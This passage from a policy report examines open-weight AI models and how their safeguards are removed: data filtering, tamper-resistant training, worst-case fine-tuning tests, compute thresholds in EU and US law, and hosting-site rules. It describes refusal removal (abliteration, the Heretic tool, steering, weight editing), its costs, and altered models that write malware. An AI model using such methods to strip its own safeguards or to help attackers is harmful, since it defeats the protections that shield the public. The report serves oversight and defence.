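| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
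| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so the cuts prevented about a sixth of the gain. K3 was also a capable starting point. In July, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model until then.

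Even the 9.5-point reduction is uncertain. The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 19, 18, 17 and 7. If the test was that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the cuts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit the percentages and would give somewhat firmer evidence.

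An attacker can also make up for a lower success rate by trying again. If every task were equally hard and each attempt succeeded with probability *p*, the share of tasks solved within *n* attempts would be

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A score of 81% in three attempts implies a success rate of about 43% per attempt. With five attempts, the released model would solve about 94% of tasks, more than the uncut version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but an attacker running the model on a private machine can easily make them.

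By Moonshot's count, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model without the cuts, but the released version did not. The company also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. An outside test broadly supports this, but the result is not reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. It was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI tested the released version, so its result doesn't show how much better the uncut one would have done.

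The cuts probably achieved so little for two reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 had learned about security was probably still there. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. O'Brien and colleagues were removing facts found in a small share of documents, but it may be impossible to remove hacking in the same way without making the model a worse programmer. Another well-funded team could also restore some of the missing training.

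Moonshot still did something useful by also training a version with no data removed and publishing the scores of both. Otherwise, outsiders would have known only that the company had removed some data, and might have assumed that the removal made a large difference.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training keeps the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguards survive changes to the weights. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for behaving well as it is, and tamper-resistant training adds a reward for behaving well after someone has tried to change it.

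The best-known early method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, the software simulates attempts to modify the model, measures how harmful the modified copies are, and adjusts the original weights to make the next attempts less successful. In simplified form, it minimises

total = a × (average harm after simulated changes) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set how much each goal matters. Suppose two candidate versions refuse equally well before any change, but the first scores 0.9 for harm after the simulated changes and the second 0.4. Ordinary safety training would see no difference between them. TAR would prefer the second, unless it had lost too much ordinary ability.

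Simulating the changes takes a lot of compute, and developers can simulate only the changes they anticipate. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was compute-intensive and delicate, and had made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks in earlier tests.

The study used circuit breaking, a method that trains a model so that harmful requests produce activations unrelated to the ones they used to produce, while activations for harmless requests stay the same. Filtered models could use a dangerous passage that someone supplied, but models with circuit breaking mostly could not. Combining filtering and circuit breaking gave the strongest protection in the study, although it still failed when someone both trained the model further and supplied documents.

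Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran the same set of tests on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences such as TAR and circuit breaking, and none of the safeguards held. They also note that developers of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, propose a newer defence that prepares a model for both refusal removal and further training, but they warn that safeguards which leave harmful knowledge in place remain vulnerable.

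A defence that makes modification harder could still be worthwhile if every user had to modify the model themselves. With open weights, one person can do this and publish the result, so the defence has to stop the most capable person willing to share a modified version.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from one version and trained others further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

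Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology beat the human expert baseline. The biology-trained version still fell short of experts on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI compared the altered versions with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" risk. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed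 that even the altered model did not reach High in either field.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what open-weight models could already do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The comparison probably favored gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the other models the same extra training.

A test like this can still underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among its weaknesses, and a later team may find better methods after the weights are released. Developers that repeat the test should therefore leave a margin between the highest score they reach and the level they consider dangerous.

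Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that judging each release against existing models can let small increases add up. If a rule allowed every new model to score two points above the best open one, ten releases could raise the best open score by 20 points without breaking the rule. Moonshot's aim of staying behind the closed models has the same weakness, because the closed models keep improving.

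### What should a published removal test measure?

Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, proposed in 2026 that anyone planning to release a leading model's weights should first try to remove its safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is very capable, he suggests a controlled release or none. He knew of no major open-weight release accompanied by published results from such a test.

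OpenAI had published part of such a test a year earlier. Wallace and colleagues reported that their version of gpt-oss without refusals declined almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on standard benchmarks, but their paper was mainly about capability and gave few details about removing the refusals. No developer appears to have published a full test since Hadley made his proposal. Moonshot's two scores measure the effect of leaving out training data, not whether the model's refusals survive modification. Anthropic removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, but it did so after the release and is a competitor of the model's developer, Z.AI.

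A good test has to measure how harmful the altered model is, not just how much it changed. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Removing the model's refusals would not change its behavior on those tasks, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only change.

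The test also has to check that the altered model still works. Hossain and colleagues count a modification only if the model's score on a difficult general exam falls by no more than 10%. For a given set of attempts, the result is then

worst case = highest harm score among altered versions that keep at least 90% of the original's ability

Suppose the original model scores 60 on the exam, so an altered version must score at least 54 to count. One altered version has a harm score of 0.9 but an exam score of only 40, and another has a harm score of 0.7 and an exam score of 56. The worst case is 0.7, because the first version's exam score is too low. Without this condition, a model that complied with every request but was too damaged to give competent answers would look the most dangerous.

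The 10% limit is a convention, and a model could lose more than that on a general exam and still keep a dangerous skill. Answers also get a higher harm score for being specific and convincing, but wrong instructions can be both. For weapons and hacking, testers would do better to measure the dangerous skill directly and compare the answers with what a search engine provides. They should also report how much time, money and expertise they used, because a model will look more resistant than it is if its developer barely tries to break it.

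Deciding what should count as passing is harder. If a model passed only when its refusals survived every attempt to remove them, every model that Hossain and colleagues tested would fail, including small ones that know nothing dangerous. The rule would amount to a ban on open weights. A more workable test would be whether the model could give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack once someone had removed its refusals. A weak model would pass easily, but a strong one would pass only if it lacked the relevant knowledge and skill and its developer could show that neither further training within a stated budget nor supplied documents would make up for the lack.

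That standard needs a fixed danger level, which someone other than the developer should set, and a tester with no stake in the result. Removing the refusals takes little effort, as Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 showed. Measuring what the altered model can do takes more time and expertise, so outside testers would need the weights well before the release date.

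## Compute thresholds and the legal duties of modifiers

Measuring how dangerous an altered model is takes too much time and expertise for a regulator to require it after every change. Lawmakers therefore need a simpler way to decide which developers and modifiers should have duties. The European Union, California and New York all rely heavily on the amount of computation used to train a model. This measure works much better for original developers than for modifiers.

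### Why laws count computation

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) above which legal duties begin. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP for training a general-purpose model. Regulators presume that a model above this threshold is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and markets it under its own name, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

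The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives mostly practical reasons for using training compute as a threshold. Compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it was trained on in a single number. Developers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training starts, because they have to reserve the computers. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly selects companies that can afford safety staff.

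The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. But it gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech, which doesn't qualify because it does just one task.

The count also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. Two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, have the same total even if only one developer filtered weapons biology out of the training data. Training a model to refuse requests takes a small share of the computation, so the total barely reflects safeguards. When a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), the Commission lets the developer exclude the computation that trained the larger model from the count.

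### Estimating the total

For each token, a model multiplies roughly every weight by an activation and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2ND FLOP to process D tokens.

Training also requires working backwards through the layers to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computation again. The total is therefore

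training compute ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

The Commission suggests this formula for large language models that use all their weights for every token. For other models, N should be the number of weights in use at a time. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time, so training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below 10²⁵ despite the model's size.

Developers can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips actually reached. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

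### Europe's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. In July 2025 the Commission proposed that a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

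Modifiers often don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. In that case, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, notes that the rule never applies to the original provider, whose further training always counts as work on the same model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would therefore count as one model, because Z.AI made both from the same base, and Z.AI's duties would continue even though GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking. If customers fine-tune a model through the provider's own service, the Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding whether the customer or the provider made the change.

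The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of text takes more computation in a larger model. If a modifier fine-tunes the whole model, N cancels out and the rule compares only the amounts of text:

6N × (new tokens) > ⅓ × 6N × (original tokens), so new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took

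6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the line for modifiers is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Making a steering vector only requires the model to read the paired texts, so 2ND applies. Fine-tuning requires 6ND.

| Change to the 70-billion-weight model | FLOP | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector from 100,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 part in 150 million |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 500,000 |
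| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1 part in 17,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | All of it |

O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to teach their filtered models the biology that filtering had left out. Even an attempt to restore dangerous knowledge on that scale would use far less compute than the threshold.

The compute figure for steering is, if anything, too high. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the weights. Making a steering vector doesn't change any weights, so the compute that counts under this rule is arguably zero.

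Model editing does change the weights, but it takes very little compute. In tests with the EasyEdit library, ten ROME edits to a model with 7 billion weights took 188 seconds. One chip running for that long at half of a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than a millionth of even the lower fallback.

The Commission wants a merged model's cumulative total to include the compute used to train every model that went into it. Merging two unrelated models like the one in the example would bring the total to 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, although the merging itself takes almost no computation. People usually merge versions of the same base model, however, and the Commission doesn't explain whether to count the shared training once, which would hardly change the total, or twice.

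### Does removing refusals change systemic risk?

Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3. If it rented chips at $2 an hour and ran them at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, it used 2,200 chip-hours and about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly 1/850 of the higher fallback threshold and 12% of the lower one. The Commission doesn't count computation used for testing, so the relevant figure may be smaller.

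On a broad reading of the guidelines, removing a model's refusals could make the modifier a provider. The test is whether the change is significant, and the guidelines list systemic risk separately from capabilities. A model that used to refuse most attackers and now helps them could do more large-scale harm, even if the change took little compute. The one-third compute threshold is only an indicator, and the Commission acknowledges that each case needs its own assessment.

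On a narrow reading, removing a model's refusals could not create systemic risk, because the AI Act ties that risk to a model's most advanced capabilities and removing refusals adds none. The European Commission also won't let a developer escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, since it regards the underlying risk as still present. By the same logic, removing the safeguards does not create that risk. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission goes further and writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing the one-third compute threshold.

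The Commission is more likely to follow the narrow reading, because it wrote those answers and enforces the rules. But the broad reading fits the wording of the test, and the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say, could still adopt it.

Most altered models would probably still fall outside the systemic-risk category, which exists only for the most advanced models. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the 10²⁵ threshold.

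### What a modifier would have to do

If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier who becomes a provider has limited duties, which cover only the modification. The modifier must document what changed, adopt a copyright policy for any new training data and publish a summary of those data. The documentation duty does not apply if the modifier releases the model under a genuinely free licence and makes its weights and basic information public. Someone who removed a model's refusals with very little data would have little remaining paperwork, and it would do nothing to address misuse.

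If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission and reducing the risks. Someone who had removed the model's main safeguard probably couldn't reduce the risks without restoring it. On the broad reading, the rule would therefore come close to a ban on publishing refusal-removed versions of the most capable models.

Hobbyists may also avoid a provider's duties. Someone is a provider only if they place the model on the EU market, and the AI Act defines supply to the market as taking place "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives a model away to attract customers could meet that condition, while a person who uploads one for fun might not.

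### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament approved on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU. The law postponed some deadlines, added two prohibitions and gave new powers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The one-third rule, which is in the guidelines rather than the Act, appears unchanged.

The 10²⁵ threshold has faced more calls for revision. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the Commission had still not committed to a revision by April 2026, although observers expected tens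 of models to pass the threshold within months. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would also raise the higher fallback for modifiers tenfold, to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under these rules to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

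The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. There is no sign of a case against a downstream modifier.

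Uuk also reports on an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. Checking a modifier would be harder still, because someone can make a steering vector on a laptop, while a large training run occupies a data centre for weeks.

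### California and New York

No comparable federal law is in force, but California and New York have set their own rules for the most computation-heavy models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It will not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

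Both laws apply to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a "frontier developer" in California is someone who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people. New York uses the same revenue threshold, according to Davis Polk.

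California and New York count later changes to a model differently than Europe does. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute total covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". The New York definition in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* is almost the same, referring to changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

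Counting the compute from original training and later fine-tuning together makes the legal status of small modifiers unclear. Suppose an open-weight model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a student fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. The new version's total is above 10²⁶ because it includes the original run, so a literal reading would mean the student has trained a frontier model. But the student supplied a negligible part of the total, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the bill's target as "the largest developers of the most powerful models". A court would probably side with the student. Even if it didn't, the student would face only the lighter duties, because their revenue would be below the threshold for the heavier ones.

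Steering is an easier case because it doesn't train the frontier model. If the steering vector is trained, the user trains only the vector.

Editing falls between the two. A person who rewrites a fact or removes refusals has changed the weights, perhaps materially, and the operations involved would count towards the total. But it isn't obvious that they "trained" the model, since editing is meant to avoid training.

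These questions may matter little now, because they arise only if an open-weight model passes 10²⁶ training operations. A model that used 32 billion weights at a time, like Kimi K2, would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

| | EU AI Act and guidelines | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the original model | 10²³ FLOP (general-purpose); 10²⁵ (systemic risk) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
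| How later changes count | Compared with a third of the original total | Added to the original total | Added to the original total |
| Steering | Doesn't make the user a provider | Almost certainly not training | Almost certainly not training |
| Editing, including refusal removal | Far below the line in most cases; arguable if systemic risk rises | Probably not training | Probably not training |
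| Light fine-tuning | Far below the line | Unclear if the original is above 10²⁶ | Unclear if the original is above 10²⁶ |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

California once considered a separate compute threshold for modifiers. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A model with 70 billion weights would reach that threshold after fine-tuning on about 71 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as the original training used in the earlier example.

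Lawmakers also narrowed SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. According to another California State Assembly analysis, they excluded models below the compute threshold and removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust a definition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and can recommend changes.

New York's amended RAISE Act replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the earlier version also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. IRMI's definition of a frontier model under the amended law has no separate test for distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency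 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department could still clarify how the law applies to modifiers.

### Sparing small modifiers

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that most people could build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold at the time, but it expects more to do so as modifiers use more computation.

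This is a reasonable defence. Most modifications are harmless, and a start-up that adapts a model for customer service shouldn't need a lawyer to find out whether it has become an AI provider. A compute threshold lets it check for itself before it starts. Regulators also couldn't cope with a much lower threshold. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original refusal-removed models by March 2026, or 96 for each member of the AI Office's evaluation unit. These are only a small part of all modified models.

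Critics can reply that the compute threshold misses the changes that matter most for misuse. A publisher who trained a 70-billion-weight model on 6 trillion tokens of Indonesian text would exceed it, but someone who removed the refusals from a model that can break into computer networks probably would not.

Lowering the threshold would not fix this. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of polite letters takes 300 times as much computation as making a steering vector from 100,000 tokens. A threshold low enough to cover the steering vector would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model of the same size. Compute is a rough guide to how capable a new model will be, but no compute threshold would separate harmful modifications from harmless ones.

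The rule leaves responsibility for small changes with the original provider. The Commission says it holds large modifiers responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a change affects systemic risk. Refusal removal is easy to foresee, so that reasoning doesn't excuse the provider from considering it. A developer that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model should therefore have to assess what the model can do without its refusals, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Whether this happens depends on what the AI Office demands. If the original model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, nobody has that duty unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

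### Triggers other than compute

The Commission's power to designate models is the closest current law comes to a trigger based on capability. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. For example, it could designate a small model that was exceptionally good at hacking. California has no equivalent, because lawmakers excluded models below the threshold.

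A capability trigger would be more relevant than a compute threshold, but somebody has to run the tests. Few modifiers could assess whether their model helps with biological weapons, and having thousands of them try would be dangerous. If original developers published removal tests of the kind Hadley proposed, modifiers could look up whether a model exceeded a fixed danger level. Anyone could remove refusals from a model below that level, but publishing a model above it with its refusals removed would bring duties or a penalty. The Swiss researchers who altered a Llama model to handle court rulings might be unaffected, depending on the model's test result, and they could keep the altered copy private in any case.

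The EU has already adopted a trigger based on purpose and foreseeable results. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. *AI Act*, a timeline from European Parliament Research, dates these bans to 2 December 2026.

According to the official reasoning in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training. The amount of computation is irrelevant, so a hobbyist's small image generator could be illegal to put on the market even if a far larger model is not.

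That approach would be difficult to extend to language models whose refusals have been removed. Intent is fairly clear when someone advertises a program for undressing people in photographs, but the label "uncensored" on a language model doesn't show such a purpose. The EU's rule is also lenient towards original developers, because their safeguards only need to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", and rewriting the weights is arguably a significant modification.

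The three triggers pick out different people:

| Change | More than a third of original compute | Dangerous capability without refusals | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 70-billion-weight model on 6 trillion tokens of Indonesian text | Yes | Depends on the model | No |
| Removing refusals from a small, weak model to write erotic fiction | No | No | No |
| Publishing GLM-5.3 without refusals and with no stated purpose | Probably not | Probably, for hacking | Not provable from the release alone |
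| Selling a small image generator for fake nudes of real people | No | No | Yes |

Combining several criteria would cover more of these cases than any single one. Governments could continue to use compute to identify the original developers who must test for dangerous capabilities, use the test results to decide which models people may not republish without safeguards, and ban products by purpose where the harm is obvious. The second criterion is the weakest because no government has yet set a danger level for open weights, and a level set too low would outlaw much ordinary tinkering.

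Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare two ways to reduce the risks of modification, which are regulating modifiers directly and placing duties on the original developers. They worry that direct regulation would be hard to carry out and could stifle innovation, because modifiers are so numerous and varied. They expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and think rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

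Open weights are the clearest example of that exception, because the original developer can't reliably control changes after release. A duty to prevent dangerous modifications would therefore often amount to a duty not to publish. Placing duties on modifiers avoids that result, but the authorities then have to find the modifiers, many of whom publish a single model from an account that need not reveal their identity or location.

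## Rules for hosting sites, sellers and users

A person who alters a model can stay anonymous, but the sites that store altered models and the companies that sell access to them usually have a name, an address and a bank account. They also keep some control after the original developer has lost its own, because a site can delete a file and a seller can refuse a customer.

### Hugging Face's rule about purpose

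Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed, so it evidently doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces part of the site's content policy, which bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

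A rule that uses the word "designed" can treat two models differently even if they behave identically. A model that answers every question would help with a break-in, but it would also help a novelist or translate a court ruling. A model advertised for break-ins has a stated purpose. The name and description are often the only evidence of that purpose, because the weights don't show why someone changed them.

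According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 in early October 2026 that its uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 modified to remove refusals, which people could download after accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. In the uploader's own tests, the remaining GLM-5.3 refused 7.5% of harmful requests, a rate similar to that of Anthropic's private altered copy.

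Models from other accounts stayed up even though their descriptions mention offensive hacking. The makers of one say it produced working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes in tests. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others. The site doesn't seem to apply even its narrow rule consistently. An uploader whose model is removed can also publish the same weights under a blander name.

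Hugging Face could read its ban on malicious code more broadly, to cover any model that writes malware on request. The ban would then apply to the models that stayed on the site, and probably also to the original GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic bypassed with simple techniques.

Another clause requires users to take steps, before uploading a model, to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. One model with its refusals removed complied with every request for help with terrorism in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, so its uploader would have trouble showing that they had taken such steps. But ConductAtlas labels the clause as being for Australian users, and it may not bind anyone else.

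When its community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face can make the model less visible in feeds and rankings, ask the owner to make it private, put it behind a gate or, as the last option it lists, delete it. Reducing visibility may have more effect than it seems to, because application developers mostly choose altered models that are easy to find and install.

Stokel-Walker thinks these questions matter more since Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does, which might make the site stricter. But Nvidia also sells the chips people use to run open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to keep many of them on the site.

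### GitHub and Ollama

GitHub hosts Heretic, the program that automates refusal removal. It does not allow AI projects meant for making sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers any project that even suggests one of these uses, and GitHub considers how the maintainers market it, what they link to and what help they give users. This test of intent is broader than Hugging Face's "designed" standard, but GitHub's ban covers fewer subjects and leaves out hacking.

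GitHub has a separate policy for hacking code. It forbids using the site in direct support of an unlawful attack, such as delivering malware to victims. It allows "dual-use content", meaning code useful for both research and attacks, and assumes that people post it with good intentions. If abuse becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict a project, usually by requiring people to log in, and it lifts the restriction when it can. The law firm Akerman reports that GitHub takes the same view in the debate over refusal removal. Heretic is therefore probably safe on GitHub unless its developer promotes a banned use.

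The same GitHub policy treats npm, a code package service, as a place to install and run code rather than to do research. Hosts could make a similar distinction for models. A researcher who studies refusal needs an altered model's weights but not a one-command installer such as Ollama, which many application developers depend on.

Ollama's registry includes altered models. According to Ollama's *Privacy Policy*, the company doesn't see prompts when people run models on their own computers, and it processes prompts sent to its cloud models only briefly. In its *Terms of Service*, Ollama tells users not to base critical decisions on AI outputs without checking them, but this doesn't stop someone who wants a dangerous answer. The company's main control over local use is its choice of which models to list.

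### What removal would achieve

Requiring hosts to take down models that have had their refusals removed would mostly affect people who use whatever is easiest to get, and determined users would look elsewhere. A handful of accounts made most of the repackaged copies, so hosts could enforce much of the requirement with few decisions.

Image models provide the best evidence of how this happens. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing them, announced a ban on models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had promised the original uploaders "a short period of time" before removal, which also gave these users time to copy the models.

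The episode shows that when one site removes models, they may simply move to another. It doesn't show how many models were lost in the move, or how many people followed them. The users also had another large, free host available. If Hugging Face itself removed altered language models, they would probably end up on smaller sites or file-sharing networks, where fewer application developers would find them. Heretic's developer is already preparing for that possibility.

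Moderators also make mistakes, and at Hugging Face they have removed political satire while missing tools for sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that could make China's president sing, but kept hosting models that did the same for Joe Biden. In one case, a co-founder explained that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of a separate piece of software. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found tools on the site for making pornographic images of celebrities, in violation of its policy.

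A law that punished hosts only for leaving up dangerous models would lead them to delete more harmless ones. Security testers and novelists would lose models they use lawfully, and researchers would lose models they study. Much of the evidence about altered models, including Fafuła's experiment and Sokhansanj's compliance tests, comes from copies that other people published.

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids some of these problems by generally making hosts liable for users' illegal content only if they know about it, for example from a complaint, and don't act quickly. The law also prevents governments from making hosts monitor everything they store. But the liability rule concerns illegal content, and a language model isn't illegal merely because it doesn't refuse requests.

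Tools for making fake nudes have a weaker claim to protection. In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most-used image-editing apps on Hugging Face, and seven produced a fake nude when given a simple request. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI Forensics also found that only 3% of such tools had moderation.

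People used these apps through Hugging Face's website, so filters there could have blocked their requests, but such filters can't block requests to a model that someone has downloaded. The EU's new ban on systems that generate such images gives regulators a clearer basis for action.

### Selling access without publishing the weights

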